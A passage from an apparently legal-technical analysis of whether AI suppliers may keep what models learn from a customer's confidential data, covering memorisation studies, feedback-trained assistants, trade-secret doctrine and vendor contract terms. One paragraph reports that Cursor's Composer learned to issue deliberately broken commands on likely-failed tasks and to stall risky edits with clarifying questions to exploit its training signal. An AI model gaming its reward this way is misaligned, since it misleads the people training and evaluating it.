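With real text, the researchers found that models memorised individual examples until they ran out of room, then relied more on patterns shared between examples. For models that train on far more text than they can hold, they predict that a standard test could not show whether an average example had been in the training data. The prediction is about averages, so it is compatible with the recovery of the complete *Harry Potter*. It also gives little support to a supplier's claim that its model is too small to contain a customer's secret. The failure pattern from the last section, with three measurements of ten plausible values each, takes about 10 bits to specify, so any model has room for it.

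### Whether memorisation can mark off a secret

Morris and colleagues divide what a model learns into two parts that look a good deal like the courts' division between secrets and skill. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset, and generalisation is information about the process that produced the data. To separate them for an example $x$, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

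$$m(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

If both models predict $x$ equally well, then $m(x) = 0$ and the trained model has memorised nothing specific.

This distinction works for a sentence in a novel, but it can wrongly class the manufacturer's most valuable knowledge as general ability. The early-warning pattern will appear in next year's records too, so a model that has learned it has generalised. An engineer might call that skill, but a judge could still find that the pattern is a trade secret.

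The result depends on the reference model. Suppose the old supplier's model predicts an 80% chance of a breakdown from the pattern. If the reference also trained on the manufacturer's records, it will predict about the same chance, and the measure will be near zero. If the reference trained only on other factories' records and predicts 10%, the measure is $\log_2(0.8/0.1) = 3$ bits. The second reference is better for a trade secret case, because protection depends on what others in the trade know or could readily find out. But an expert who uses it is no longer measuring recitation and is close to running the retraining comparison that the manufacturer could ask for in discovery.

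A verbatim test can show that a model reproduces a troubleshooting playbook word for word, but not that it can explain the playbook in other words. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote scenes with the book's characters and events but none of its long passages, and scored zero. That may be a reasonable score in a study of copied text, but the owner of a secret process would lose as much from a good summary as from a copy.

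A process learned as a habit is even harder to detect. Suppose the playbook tells technicians to check a pump's alignment before replacing its bearing, because the manufacturer discovered at some expense that new bearings otherwise kept failing. A model trained on thousands of the manufacturer's repair logs may recommend the same order of work to every customer without being able to quote or explain the rule. None of these extraction studies tests for this, so an expert would again need the retraining comparison.

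Verbatim tests also detect much text that is not secret, such as the Bible verses that Phi 4 reproduces. And a model can perform well by recalling memorised text. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models and found that those that could complete more riddles nearly word for word were also the best at answering them, which suggests that they were retrieving answers more than reasoning. So a supplier cannot use good performance to show that its model has acquired only general ability.

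Employment law would not require recitation either. Nobody in the Washington case asked whether Darwin Rieck could recite his client list in order, and an engineer who remembers a secret tolerance still knows the secret even if she has forgotten the sentence that stated it. Recitation is good evidence that a model has kept a document, but a model may still have kept information from a document it cannot recite.

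### Traces that a model does not recite

Some experiments test what models learn from documents beyond the ability to recite them. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) invented a set of events and generated news articles, blog posts, corporate documents and other texts about them. They then fine-tuned several models on ordinary web text with these documents mixed in at 5% of the total. The models became better at multiple-choice questions about the events, although they had never seen the questions. The gains came early in training, well before the strongest models could recite the endings of all the documents.

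The conditions that helped models memorise a text also differed from those that helped them learn its content. When the researchers trained models on short, structured lists of the same facts, the models memorised the lists quickly but improved least on the questions. They learned the facts better from varied documents. A company's records usually describe the same equipment in many forms, from emails to repair logs, so this evidence suggests that a model could learn their content well while doing poorly on a recitation test.

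The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from learning facts. The models also improved, though slightly less, on questions about invented events that the researchers had kept out of training. They may have picked up the style of the invented world, or the events may have overlapped more than intended. A manufacturer that relied on such a quiz would have the same problem, because a model trained on any factory's records might answer better just from learning what factory records look like.

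Repetition strongly affects what a model memorises. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models were less likely to answer correctly about facts that were rare in their training data. It also points out that a model may answer correctly when a question uses one name for a thing and wrongly when it uses another, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing. Comparing probabilities can detect weaker memorisation. In *Hubble* (2025), as few as four copies of a sentence planted in the training data were enough for models to give it a higher probability than a paraphrase.

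Tan, Du and Feng (2026) give the clearest numbers for secrets stored in a fine-tuned model in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained adapters on made-up personnel records that included random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information. The table shows the average amount stored and the rough odds, calculated from that amount, that the model would produce the right identifier when asked.

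| Copies in the training data | Bits stored, of 26.4 | Rough odds of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

After one copy, the right number was more than twenty times more likely than a blind guess, but no user would ever see it. The increase hardly matters for an identifier, which is useless until it is complete, but it does for a failure pattern, because a model that leans slightly towards the right warning gives slightly better warnings. The experiment used a small model and synthetic records, so the exact figures will not carry over to a supplier's product.

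Tan and colleagues measured the capacity of adapters at 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, and estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes. That can be enough to get past a company's internal restrictions. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that if a company fine-tunes one model on several departments' files, employees may be able to get information from the model that they have no permission to see.

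The training method also affects what a model memorises. In the same experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the adapter by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers and never shows it the right one. The adapter stored none of the planted secrets, because the model almost never guessed them and so was rarely rewarded for them. Cursor trains its programming model with this kind of reward, which is some reassurance to its customers. But the adapter did store answers that the model already produced often, and for a programming assistant these could include code repeated from a customer's files.

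## Assistants that learn from a customer's staff: applying the employee test to a model

The manufacturer's old supplier trained its model on records, but software can also learn from the people who use it. Suppose the supplier had put an assistant on the technicians' screens to suggest what to check next. Each time a technician followed, corrected or ignored a suggestion, the supplier would gain a little evidence about how the manufacturer keeps its plant running. Two such assistants are well documented, one in customer support and one in programming.

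### A support assistant trained on the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies an assistant for technical support agents at a large American software company. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. A separate AI supplier built it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on the company's recorded chats, each labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers so that the model would learn habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer.

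The researchers had 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines. About 1,600 of these agents got the assistant, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two of the supplier's employees ran the training sessions, so agents on the same team started at different times. This let the researchers compare each agent's change in output with the change over the same months among agents who were still working without the assistant:

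$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the number of problems that agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ captures changes that affected all agents that month, $\alpha_i$ is the agent's usual level, $X_{it}$ controls for time in the job, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before. The assistant's effect, $\beta$, was 0.30 extra problems an hour, about 15% of the average of 1.97.

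Novices and the least skilled agents gained the most. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The most skilled fifth became no more productive, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly.

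One would expect this pattern if the model was passing on the best agents' habits, which those agents already had. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the customers' questions may have changed too. Results from one company in 2020 and 2021 may not hold elsewhere. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which AI improved the conversations without solving more of the underlying problems and disrupted the work of top performers.

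Technical faults sometimes cut off the suggestions. During these faults, agents who had used the assistant for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The estimates are noisy because faults were rare, but the gain appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely and not among those who had often ignored them. The first group had apparently learned some of the know-how that the model had absorbed from their colleagues. A novice who learned to handle chats this way could take the habit to a rival as general skill, and deleting the model would not recover it.

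### A programming assistant trained on yes and no

Cursor's Tab model learns from a much simpler signal. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turned those key presses into training. In their simplified version, the model scores 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion scores on average

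$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of reactions to learn from. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the rate at which programmers accepted them rose by 28%.

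Learning when to show nothing hardly takes anyone's secret, but the training does use customers' code. The program works out how to move the weights $\theta$ from an average over many suggestions:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the suggestion, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes that suggestion for that code. An accepted suggestion becomes more likely in code that resembles $s$. Each customer's code therefore affects how the weights change, although this method never trains the model to reproduce the code.

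In the manufacturer's plant, reactions like these could reveal a secret that nobody had typed. Suppose the assistant suggests replacing a bearing at various vibration readings, and the technicians agree only above a figure that the manufacturer worked out itself. If the figure could be any of a thousand values, ten well-chosen suggestions would be enough to find it, because each yes or no halves the range and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Real training is far less efficient. Jackson and colleagues report that the feedback used to train Composer, Cursor's larger model, is noisy and that training on it needs large batches to show progress, but the technicians would be reacting to suggestions every day for years.

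Few products learn this way yet. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a newsletter article, counts more than twenty startups built around some form of learning after deployment. It predicts that routine weight updates will come first in high-volume work with clear feedback, and describes customer support as one of the clearest early markets for continual learning in general.

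### The employee test on three kinds of learning

Suppose the old supplier's assistant has learned three things from the manufacturer's records and technicians. It can recite the troubleshooting playbook. It has learned the exact figures for vibration, temperature and time since last service that together precede a certain pump's failure by three weeks. It has also become better at diagnosis generally. For example, it now asks about recent repairs before recommending a new part. The table applies to each the questions courts ask about a departing employee.

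| Question | The playbook, word for word | The failure threshold | A better sense of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it secret? | Yes, except passages taken from the pump maker's own manual | Yes, unless the trade already knows it | Mostly not |
| Is it particular to this source? | Yes | Partly, because other factories may run the same pump | No, other factories would teach much the same |
| Can someone state it separately? | Yes, it is a document | Yes, as a set of figures | No |
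| Would an honest recipient have recognised it as the manufacturer's? | Yes | Probably, given the confidential records it came from | Probably not |
| Who contributed more? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer supplied the experience, but the supplier's training may have found the figures | The supplier, its other customers and the base model's training data |
| Could the learner still do its work without it? | Yes | Yes, with slightly worse warnings | No |
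| What would show use? | Plain questions that bring out the text | Invented machine histories and a comparison with a retrained model | Only a general improvement, which could have many causes |

The fourth question needs adapting, because software has no conscience. A judge could sensibly ask the question about the supplier's staff who chose the training data. They may never have seen the threshold, but they knew that one customer had supplied the records in confidence, and they wanted the records because they were informative.

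These answers put the playbook on the manufacturer's side. Brown calls such a text a canonical document, a company's authoritative statement of what it understands to be true, and notes that these documents are especially useful for teaching a generic system how a particular organisation works. According to Terms.Law's *Noncompetes, NDAs And AI-Enhanced Job Hopping* (2025), the stricter judges treat deliberately memorising a secret and using it for a competitor as misappropriation. Training a model on the playbook is deliberate, even if the supplier did not intend the model to recite it. The manufacturer could also claim copyright infringement, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that American courts have not yet addressed whether a model is itself a copy of its training material. The trade secret claim does not depend on that question.

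The threshold should usually go to the manufacturer too, though this is more open to dispute. It resembles the safety margin in SI Handling's friction figure, which the judges protected because measuring a working conveyor would not reveal it. The supplier would rather compare the model to Holloway, the factory manager whose memories of the plant the court could not separate from his general knowledge. That comparison is weaker because an expert can feed a model thousands of invented pump histories and find the point at which the warnings begin, a test nobody could have run on Holloway.

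The manufacturer would still lose if the pump maker printed the same limits in its handbook, because the limits would not be secret. It would also struggle if it had never written the figures down. *AI and Trade Secret Protection*, by the consultancy Ankura, advises companies to document their know-how, including lessons from failures, because the law can protect only an identifiable secret.

Some learned content falls between the threshold and general diagnosis. Brown points out that a company's ontology, its scheme for sorting failures, causes and repairs, may reflect years of experience even though it contains no single valuable figure. A model trained on records arranged that way may learn to make the same distinctions. The manufacturer could claim the scheme if it can describe the scheme in detail and show that the model follows those details. The Texas appeal over self-driving trucks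 suggests that a broad resemblance between two schemes would not be enough.

The supplier keeps the general skill of diagnosing problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that the best support agents ask more questions before offering a solution. No company could plausibly claim that habit as a secret, and SI Handling lost a similar claim to its engineers' "know-how". Yet such habits may account for much of the gain they measured. Under the employee test, a customer keeps the knowledge that is easiest to identify but may lose the most valuable part of what its staff taught the software.

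### How far a model resembles an employee

Judges designed the test for people, and part of it makes little sense for a model. They ask whether a ban would shut the learner out of suitable work, because the learner has to earn a living, which a model does not. The supplier has a business to protect, and its staff have jobs, but the Restatement was concerned with workers whom a former employer could stop from using any of their training. Firms that receive confidential information often ask for a residuals clause, which suggests they do not rely on the employee rule, since they would hardly need the clause if the rule already covered them.

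An employee who changes jobs may reveal a secret to one competitor, but a supplier can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, and those copies can advise every competitor on the same day. That could destroy the secret. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that the harm can be technically irreversible once a model's parameters have absorbed the information.

A supplier can also examine and change a model in ways that nobody can examine or change a person. In PepsiCo's case the judges had only Redmond's word that he would keep its plans out of his new work, and they did not believe him. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor's model, Composer, learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which Cursor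 found by monitoring how often the model edited code. Cursor corrected both habits by changing what the training counted. However, changing how a model behaves from now on is easier than removing a particular thing it knows.

All three differences favour stricter treatment of models, but there are two reasons for leniency. The public gains when useful knowledge spreads, whether people or models carry it, and it is hard to specify a secret that exists only as a pattern in weights.

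### The case for treating a model like a worker

Suppose the supplier had sent a service engineer to the factory instead of software. After five years she would be better at diagnosing pumps anywhere, and nobody would expect the supplier to keep her away from its other customers. She would not be allowed to pass on the threshold, but she could use everything else she had learned. A rule that took the same general skill away from software would protect only what the manufacturer could not have stopped her from using, and other factories would have more breakdowns.

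Judge Adams argued in *SI Handling* that consumers benefit when skill moves to where it is most useful, and the argument works just as well when software moves it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes researchers already carrying tacit expertise and methods from one AI company to another despite their confidentiality agreements. The novices in the support company also benefited from transferred skill. The manufacturer itself probably chose the supplier's product because earlier customers had made it good.

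The comparison with the engineer is weaker for software because software can work in many plants at once. Companies can tolerate her freedom partly because she can be in only one. If software had a general freedom, companies may also show it less, as the court in *Wexler v. Greenberg* predicted employers would do with staff.

There is some evidence of this among workers. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports an online survey experiment with full-time workers in the United States. Those who learned that data from their work could train AI to replicate their expertise withheld some of it out of concern for their careers.

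Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested something closer to a real decision. They gave 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a renewal discount above their approval limit. Software then condensed each person's output, written reasoning and conversations into a reusable skill, which the person could correct. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups, asking one whether AI systems could reuse the material and the other whether human professionals could. People were less willing to authorise reuse by AI. Those who authorised it shared their conversations less often than their finished work or their reasoning, partly because the conversations contained sensitive information.

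Both experiments are about individuals, and one used a simulated workplace, so they are indirect evidence of what a manufacturer would do with its failure logs. A company has the same reason to hold back, though, and gets more legal advice.

The supply of expertise could also shrink without anyone deciding to withhold it. In the support company, top agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, although these slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the model will have fewer original solutions to learn from, though they found no such decline during their study.

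### The case for a stricter rule

A stricter rule would require a supplier to get a customer's consent before using anything its model learned from that customer's confidential records for anyone else. The best argument for this rule is that the supplier chooses, before training starts, whether the learning goes into notes, a separate adapter or the shared weights, whereas Holloway could not choose which part of his memory would store the details of the plant. A supplier that picks the shared weights has itself made the secret inseparable and should not benefit from that. The Munich judges reasoned similarly about song lyrics when they said that developers created the risk of memorisation and should bear it. The main reason for letting a learner keep mixed knowledge also doesn't apply, because no worker's career is at stake.

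Such a rule would be too broad. It would forbid the supplier from using the alignment check that every competent technician performs, merely because the model was trained on the manufacturer's logs, which include it. This would give the manufacturer something close to an exclusive right over information, which the preamble to the European directive says the law should not create.

The rule would also be hard to apply. The manufacturer would claim a share of every improvement made after its data went into the model, and so would nine other customers whose data went in at the same time. Applied Predictive Technologies lost its suit because it could not say which parts of its documents were secret, and the manufacturer would be no better able to identify its secrets in a general improvement. Small factories would probably suffer most, because they lack twenty years of failure records of their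 own and depend on tools trained elsewhere.

The argument from choice is still persuasive where the manufacturer can name what it lost. A court could let the supplier keep general skill but protect a specific secret, however thoroughly training had mixed it with other knowledge. To do this, it would give almost no weight to whether the model could do its work without the secret, and ask the other six questions as before. The manufacturer would still have to prove that the threshold was secret, as the Ninth Circuit required of Comet. If it did, the supplier could not defend itself by saying that removing the threshold would require retraining the model.

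### Who owns the weights if no contract says

Parties can change the default by contract, but often their agreement covers data and does not cover learning. The supplier then starts in a strong position because it has the model file, and it can probably also claim the weights as its own trade secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a theory in which the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations" that a developer spent heavily to produce. No person wrote the weights, but Hrdy explains in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that trade secret law, unlike patent and copyright law, does not require a human creator.

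That requirement makes copyright in weights doubtful. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine, because American copyright law requires a human author. A supplier's engineers write the training program and choose the data, but the program sets the weights. The court did not decide how much human involvement is enough, so a supplier could argue that its engineers' choices make them the authors.

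A copyright claim to the weights would then face another objection, that copyright does not cover what is merely functional. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* puts model architecture and training methods in that category. Weights may belong there too, since their only purpose is to make the software work. The engineers' program is easier to protect because people wrote it.

Secrecy is a fragile substitute. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer claim them as secret, so a company that builds on a published model, as Cursor did with Kimi, can claim only what it added. Competitors can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights by training their own on its outputs, which is called distillation. Trade secret law generally allows people to study a product this way, but Hrdy points out that courts might treat distillation differently if the terms of use forbid it.

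The supplier can own a secret in the weights as a whole while the manufacturer still owns the secret threshold they contain, just as SI Handling's engineers owned their skill while the company owned the test procedure they had learned. So owning the weights does not settle whether the supplier may use them for other customers.

Nobody clearly owns a pattern that the model found on its own. The law firm DLA Piper expects AI to create new categories of "derived" or "model-dependent" trade secrets. Suppose the threshold is one of them. The manufacturer paid for the breakdowns that revealed it but has never known the figures, which makes it hard to take reasonable steps to protect them. The supplier keeps the figures confidential, but it found them only because it had the manufacturer's records. The manufacturer would do better to argue that the supplier had no right to use the records for this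 purpose than to dispute who discovered the pattern.

### The workers whose skill it was

The manufacturer and the supplier may both have rights in what the model learned, but the technicians who taught it usually have none, because their employer ordinarily owns what they produce at work, including their repair notes and corrections to the assistant. The rule on general skill lets a technician defend herself if she uses her experience in a new job, but it gives her no claim against anyone who copied that experience into software. Murphy (2021), in *How Can A Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs*, proposes widening the rule to cover things that employees created. That would protect more people from lawsuits but would still be only a defence.

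*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can keep using a worker's judgment after she leaves. In its example, a support worker replaces an assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both replies. A quality team approves the worker's reply as an example to follow, and engineers pair it with the rejected one to train an adapter for the next assistant. When the worker leaves, she still knows how to handle such customers, but she loses the tool that contains her corrections, and the company keeps using it. A rule that deletes logs after ninety days would not help if the engineers tuned a model on them in the second week.

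Data protection law gives the worker little help. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that the European right to take one's data elsewhere covers only personal data that the person provided, not what a company derived or inferred from it. The right to erasure has exceptions for records that the law requires employers to keep. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems, and even those records do not have to show which worker contributed what.

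Her bargaining position may also worsen, because an employer that wanted an expert's unwritten judgment once had to keep the expert. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI changes who should control decisions by codifying knowledge that was previously tacit and inseparable from the person who had it.

In the support company, the agents whose chats taught the model did not become more productive with it, and the researchers had no pay data, so they could not tell whether those agents benefited in other ways. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and managers said companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may need to pay people for contributing to training.

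Workers in the Cullen experiment preferred individual ownership of their data. In *Labor as Capital*, the economic model that accompanies the experiment, individual ownership stops workers from withholding what they know. But each worker who sells data strengthens the employer's position against the others, and all of them may end up worse off. Collective ownership gives the best result in the model, because workers share their knowledge and also benefit from the gains.

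Some employers are trying a voluntary version. *Creating AI Coworkers*, a randomised trial registered with the AEA RCT Registry, includes a group of employees who can earn recognition and promotion for the AI coworkers they create, and who can take intellectual property with them if they leave. The researchers expect more of these employees to take part than in a control group that gets no such offer.

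## Contract terms on what a model may learn and keep

The manufacturer and its old supplier could have avoided much of their dispute by agreeing in advance what the supplier's model was allowed to learn and what would happen to that knowledge afterwards. But most companies that buy AI services accept terms the seller wrote.

### What the standard terms promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content means the inputs a customer submits and the outputs they receive in response. OpenAI promises in its Services Agreement not to use Customer Content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI's business terms (2023) made the same promise without the exception.

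| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the customer | May use it without restriction or payment | May use it without obligation to the customer |
| Customer Content at the end | Deletes it within 30 days, unless the law requires otherwise | Destroys it on request, except backups and copies the law requires |
| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if material; signed orders mostly keep the old terms | 30 days' notice; no retroactive effect |
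| Most the customer can recover | A year's fees, unless the breach was grossly negligent or wilful | A year's fees |

The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 text of the agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, lists the same fee cap and 30-day deletion in the January 2026 version.

In a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Data governance and generative AI*, Google similarly promises not to train its general models on data from customers of Vertex AI Agent Builder, a tool for making search and chat applications. It automatically builds customer-specific models, but uses each one only within that customer's project.

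Anthropic's terms start with a ban on training, while some suppliers of business software start with permission to train. The training clause in IPsoft's *Generative AI Terms* (2024) opens with "Provider may use Inputs and Outputs to train", so a customer's protection depends on the conditions that follow. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) cites figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In 92% of AI contracts, the supplier claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed, against a market average of 63%. Such rights do not always include training, so the 92% figure probably overstates the share of suppliers that could train on customers' data.

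### Who gets the fine-tuned model

Customers sometimes want a supplier to train on their data, so the terms have to allow it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* permit fine-tuning solely for the customer's use and treat the customer's training data as Customer Content. OpenAI (2026) tells business customers that custom models are "yours alone to use", and ConductAtlas quotes another OpenAI promise not to use them to train other models. Google's cloud terms, in a 2024 copy reproduced in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, give the customer sole access to a fine-tuned Google model. Google claims no ownership of models and adapters that contain none of its intellectual property.

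These terms are mostly promises about who may use the model, and they do not entitle the customer to a copy of its weights. A copy might not help much anyway, because an adapter trained for one of OpenAI's private models does not work without that model. A right to export an adapter would therefore be most useful where the supplier built on published weights, as Cursor did with Kimi.

A customer could argue that it owns the tuned model outright. OpenAI defines output as "output from the Services based on the Input", and a model tuned on the customer's files fits that definition fairly well. If the model is output, the customer owns it and OpenAI must delete it within 30 days of the contract's end. OpenAI would answer that the model consists almost entirely of its own weights, and that the agreement gives customers no ownership of its services. Anthropic's customers would find this harder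 to argue because Anthropic limits outputs to "responses".

When a customer leaves, a duty to delete their content clearly covers the fine-tuning files but only arguably covers the tuned model. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI keeps fine-tuning files until the customer deletes them. Under a 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, deleting a tuned model also deletes its training data, which Google may keep until then to tune a replacement when it changes its models. A departing customer should therefore delete both the files and the tuned model, and get written confirmation.

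### Ways to learn without "training"

*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, lists activities that might fall outside a laboratory's promise not to train: using customers' questions to build tests for its models, write better standing instructions, decide which model should handle which request, or train a separate safety filter.

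A model can take in information from data used only to test it. Suppose the old supplier turns the manufacturer's pump questions into a test and releases whichever of 16 candidate models scores best. None of the candidates was trained on the questions, but the choice carries up to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information about the answers. A year of weekly releases could carry up to $52 \times 4 = 208$ bits, and the failure pattern from the earlier example takes only about 10 bits to specify. In practice, most of the information would concern general quality, so 208 bits is only an upper limit.

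Dinneen and Vagle want contracts to list what a supplier may do with customer information and forbid everything else. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already do this in part. OpenAI may use Customer Content only as necessary to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Anthropic treats Customer Content as confidential information, which it may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations. Building a test from one customer's questions to improve the product for others would probably breach both clauses, even if it does not count as "training".

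The protection is weaker for information that may not count as content. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using its models through Google's cloud defined a separate category of "Usage Data", such as notifications of how much a customer used the service. Volume figures reveal little, but the assistant on the technicians' screens would also record which suggestions they accepted, and those records could reveal the vibration reading at which the manufacturer replaces a bearing. A supplier could argue that a click is neither a submission nor a response, and so is not content.

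Feedback clauses create a similar problem. If a technician marks an answer as wrong and types in the correct limit, the correction is both confidential input and feedback about the service, and OpenAI may "use and exploit" feedback freely. The manufacturer could avoid the conflict with one sentence excluding information about its own business from the definition of feedback.

Older software contracts are even riskier. PYMNTS warns that a supplier's right to "improve", "build" or "enhance" its products can extend to AI training, even if the parties agreed on the wording before generative AI existed.

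Employees can also give permission without a lawyer's review. Anthropic's "Development Partner Mode" setting lets the company train on whatever the customer submits. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who shares a customised version of ChatGPT gives OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, modify and distribute its contents. A technician who uploaded the troubleshooting playbook to such an assistant and then shared the assistant could grant rights that outlast the manufacturer's contract.

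### A clause written for human memory

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes a residuals clause among the exceptions to its confidentiality duties. The manufacturer is more likely to find one in a negotiated contract with a software supplier, where it typically covers what stays in the "unaided memory" of the supplier's staff.

Suppose the old supplier signed a residuals clause, trained its model and deleted the records. It could argue that a company remembers through its systems as well as its people, and that a model answering without access to any documents is working from memory. The manufacturer would reply that "staff" means people and that "unaided" excludes software. It could add that residuals clauses exist because people can't choose what to forget, whereas the supplier chose what to train on. Some clauses exclude anything a person memorised on purpose, and training a model is also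 deliberate.

The manufacturer has the better argument if the clause mentions people. If it covers whatever "the recipient" retains, the supplier's reading is plausible and the customer should not sign it. Safer wording would exclude anything held in weights, adapters, indexes or stored notes, and anything a person recalls with the help of software.

That wording would not stop people from reusing what they learn from the logs. An engineer who cleans the failure logs before training may notice the pattern that appears three weeks before a breakdown, remember it, and later write it into another product as a simple rule. An ordinary residuals clause would allow this, and the manufacturer can prevent it only by refusing the clause or restricting who sees the logs.

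### What stays behind when the data goes home

Brown (2026), in *The enterprise AI legal issue you probably are not thinking about yet*, imagines a company that leaves a supplier after several years and gets back all its original data. The supplier's system still holds what it learned over those years, such as which sources matter and how one department's vocabulary corresponds to another's. Brown calls this the "customer-specific knowledge layer". It can include classifications, maps of how facts relate, search indexes and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

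Technology contracts usually divide everything into customer data and supplier technology, but knowledge absorbed into model weights fits neither category well. Brown compares the customer to a company that hires a freelancer and assumes it owns the copyright because it paid. A freelancer's deliverable, however, is clear to both sides.

Much of Brown's layer is easier to hand over than weights because it sits in separate files. A new supplier could adopt the manufacturer's scheme for classifying failures, but it would have to calculate its own embeddings from the documents, because embeddings work only with the model that produced them. An exit clause should therefore list the items and state whether each will be exported in a usable format, deleted, or kept in use for a fee. The supplier can neither export nor readily delete learning in shared weights, so the parties would have to agree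 on a fee or a limit on its use.

Google's proposed purchase of the business data of Spirit Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, suggests that a company's records can be worth buying separately from the business itself. A customer that lets its supplier keep what a model learns from the customer's data for free may be giving away something it could have sold.

### Whether the promises will last

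Dinneen and Vagle think laboratories have strong reasons to weaken their promises. Investors have valued these companies on the expectation of very fast growth, which requires new data and new markets. The laboratories could use business customers' information to improve their models and learn enough about an industry to compete in it. A laboratory might break its promise secretly or exploit a gap in the wording. If its model were far ahead of the rest, it could require customers to accept looser terms.

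They also expect continual learning to make deletion promises less useful. A laboratory that trains in separate runs has to store customers' data until the next run, so customers can get some protection by insisting on prompt deletion. A model that updates directly from each interaction would need no stored copy.

Their best evidence that terms can loosen concerns storage. Anthropic did not offer its model Fable 5 to organisations that had negotiated "zero data retention", under which a supplier keeps no copy of their inputs and outputs. Its terms now let it designate "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may keep for safety reviews despite any such agreement. Anthropic says it needs the data for safety and does not train on it. The example shows that a laboratory with a strong model can change what it stores, but not that Anthropic has trained on the data.

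Dinneen and Vagle acknowledge that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether any of them does this. They also say the danger may be smaller than they fear, because the knowledge needed to compete in an industry may be too tacit to reconstruct from prompts, and because customers can move to competing laboratories or run published models themselves.

In the *Fortune* opinion article *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, Chavez (2026) argues that a promise about models misses the point because the company behind them learns anyway. He writes that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated versions of customers' data to improve its features. He also cites research in which OpenAI sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations by task and job title and matched them with the organisations' financial results. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software, so he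 benefits when businesses worry about this. Still, statistics on what customers' staff do would help a laboratory decide which product to build next.

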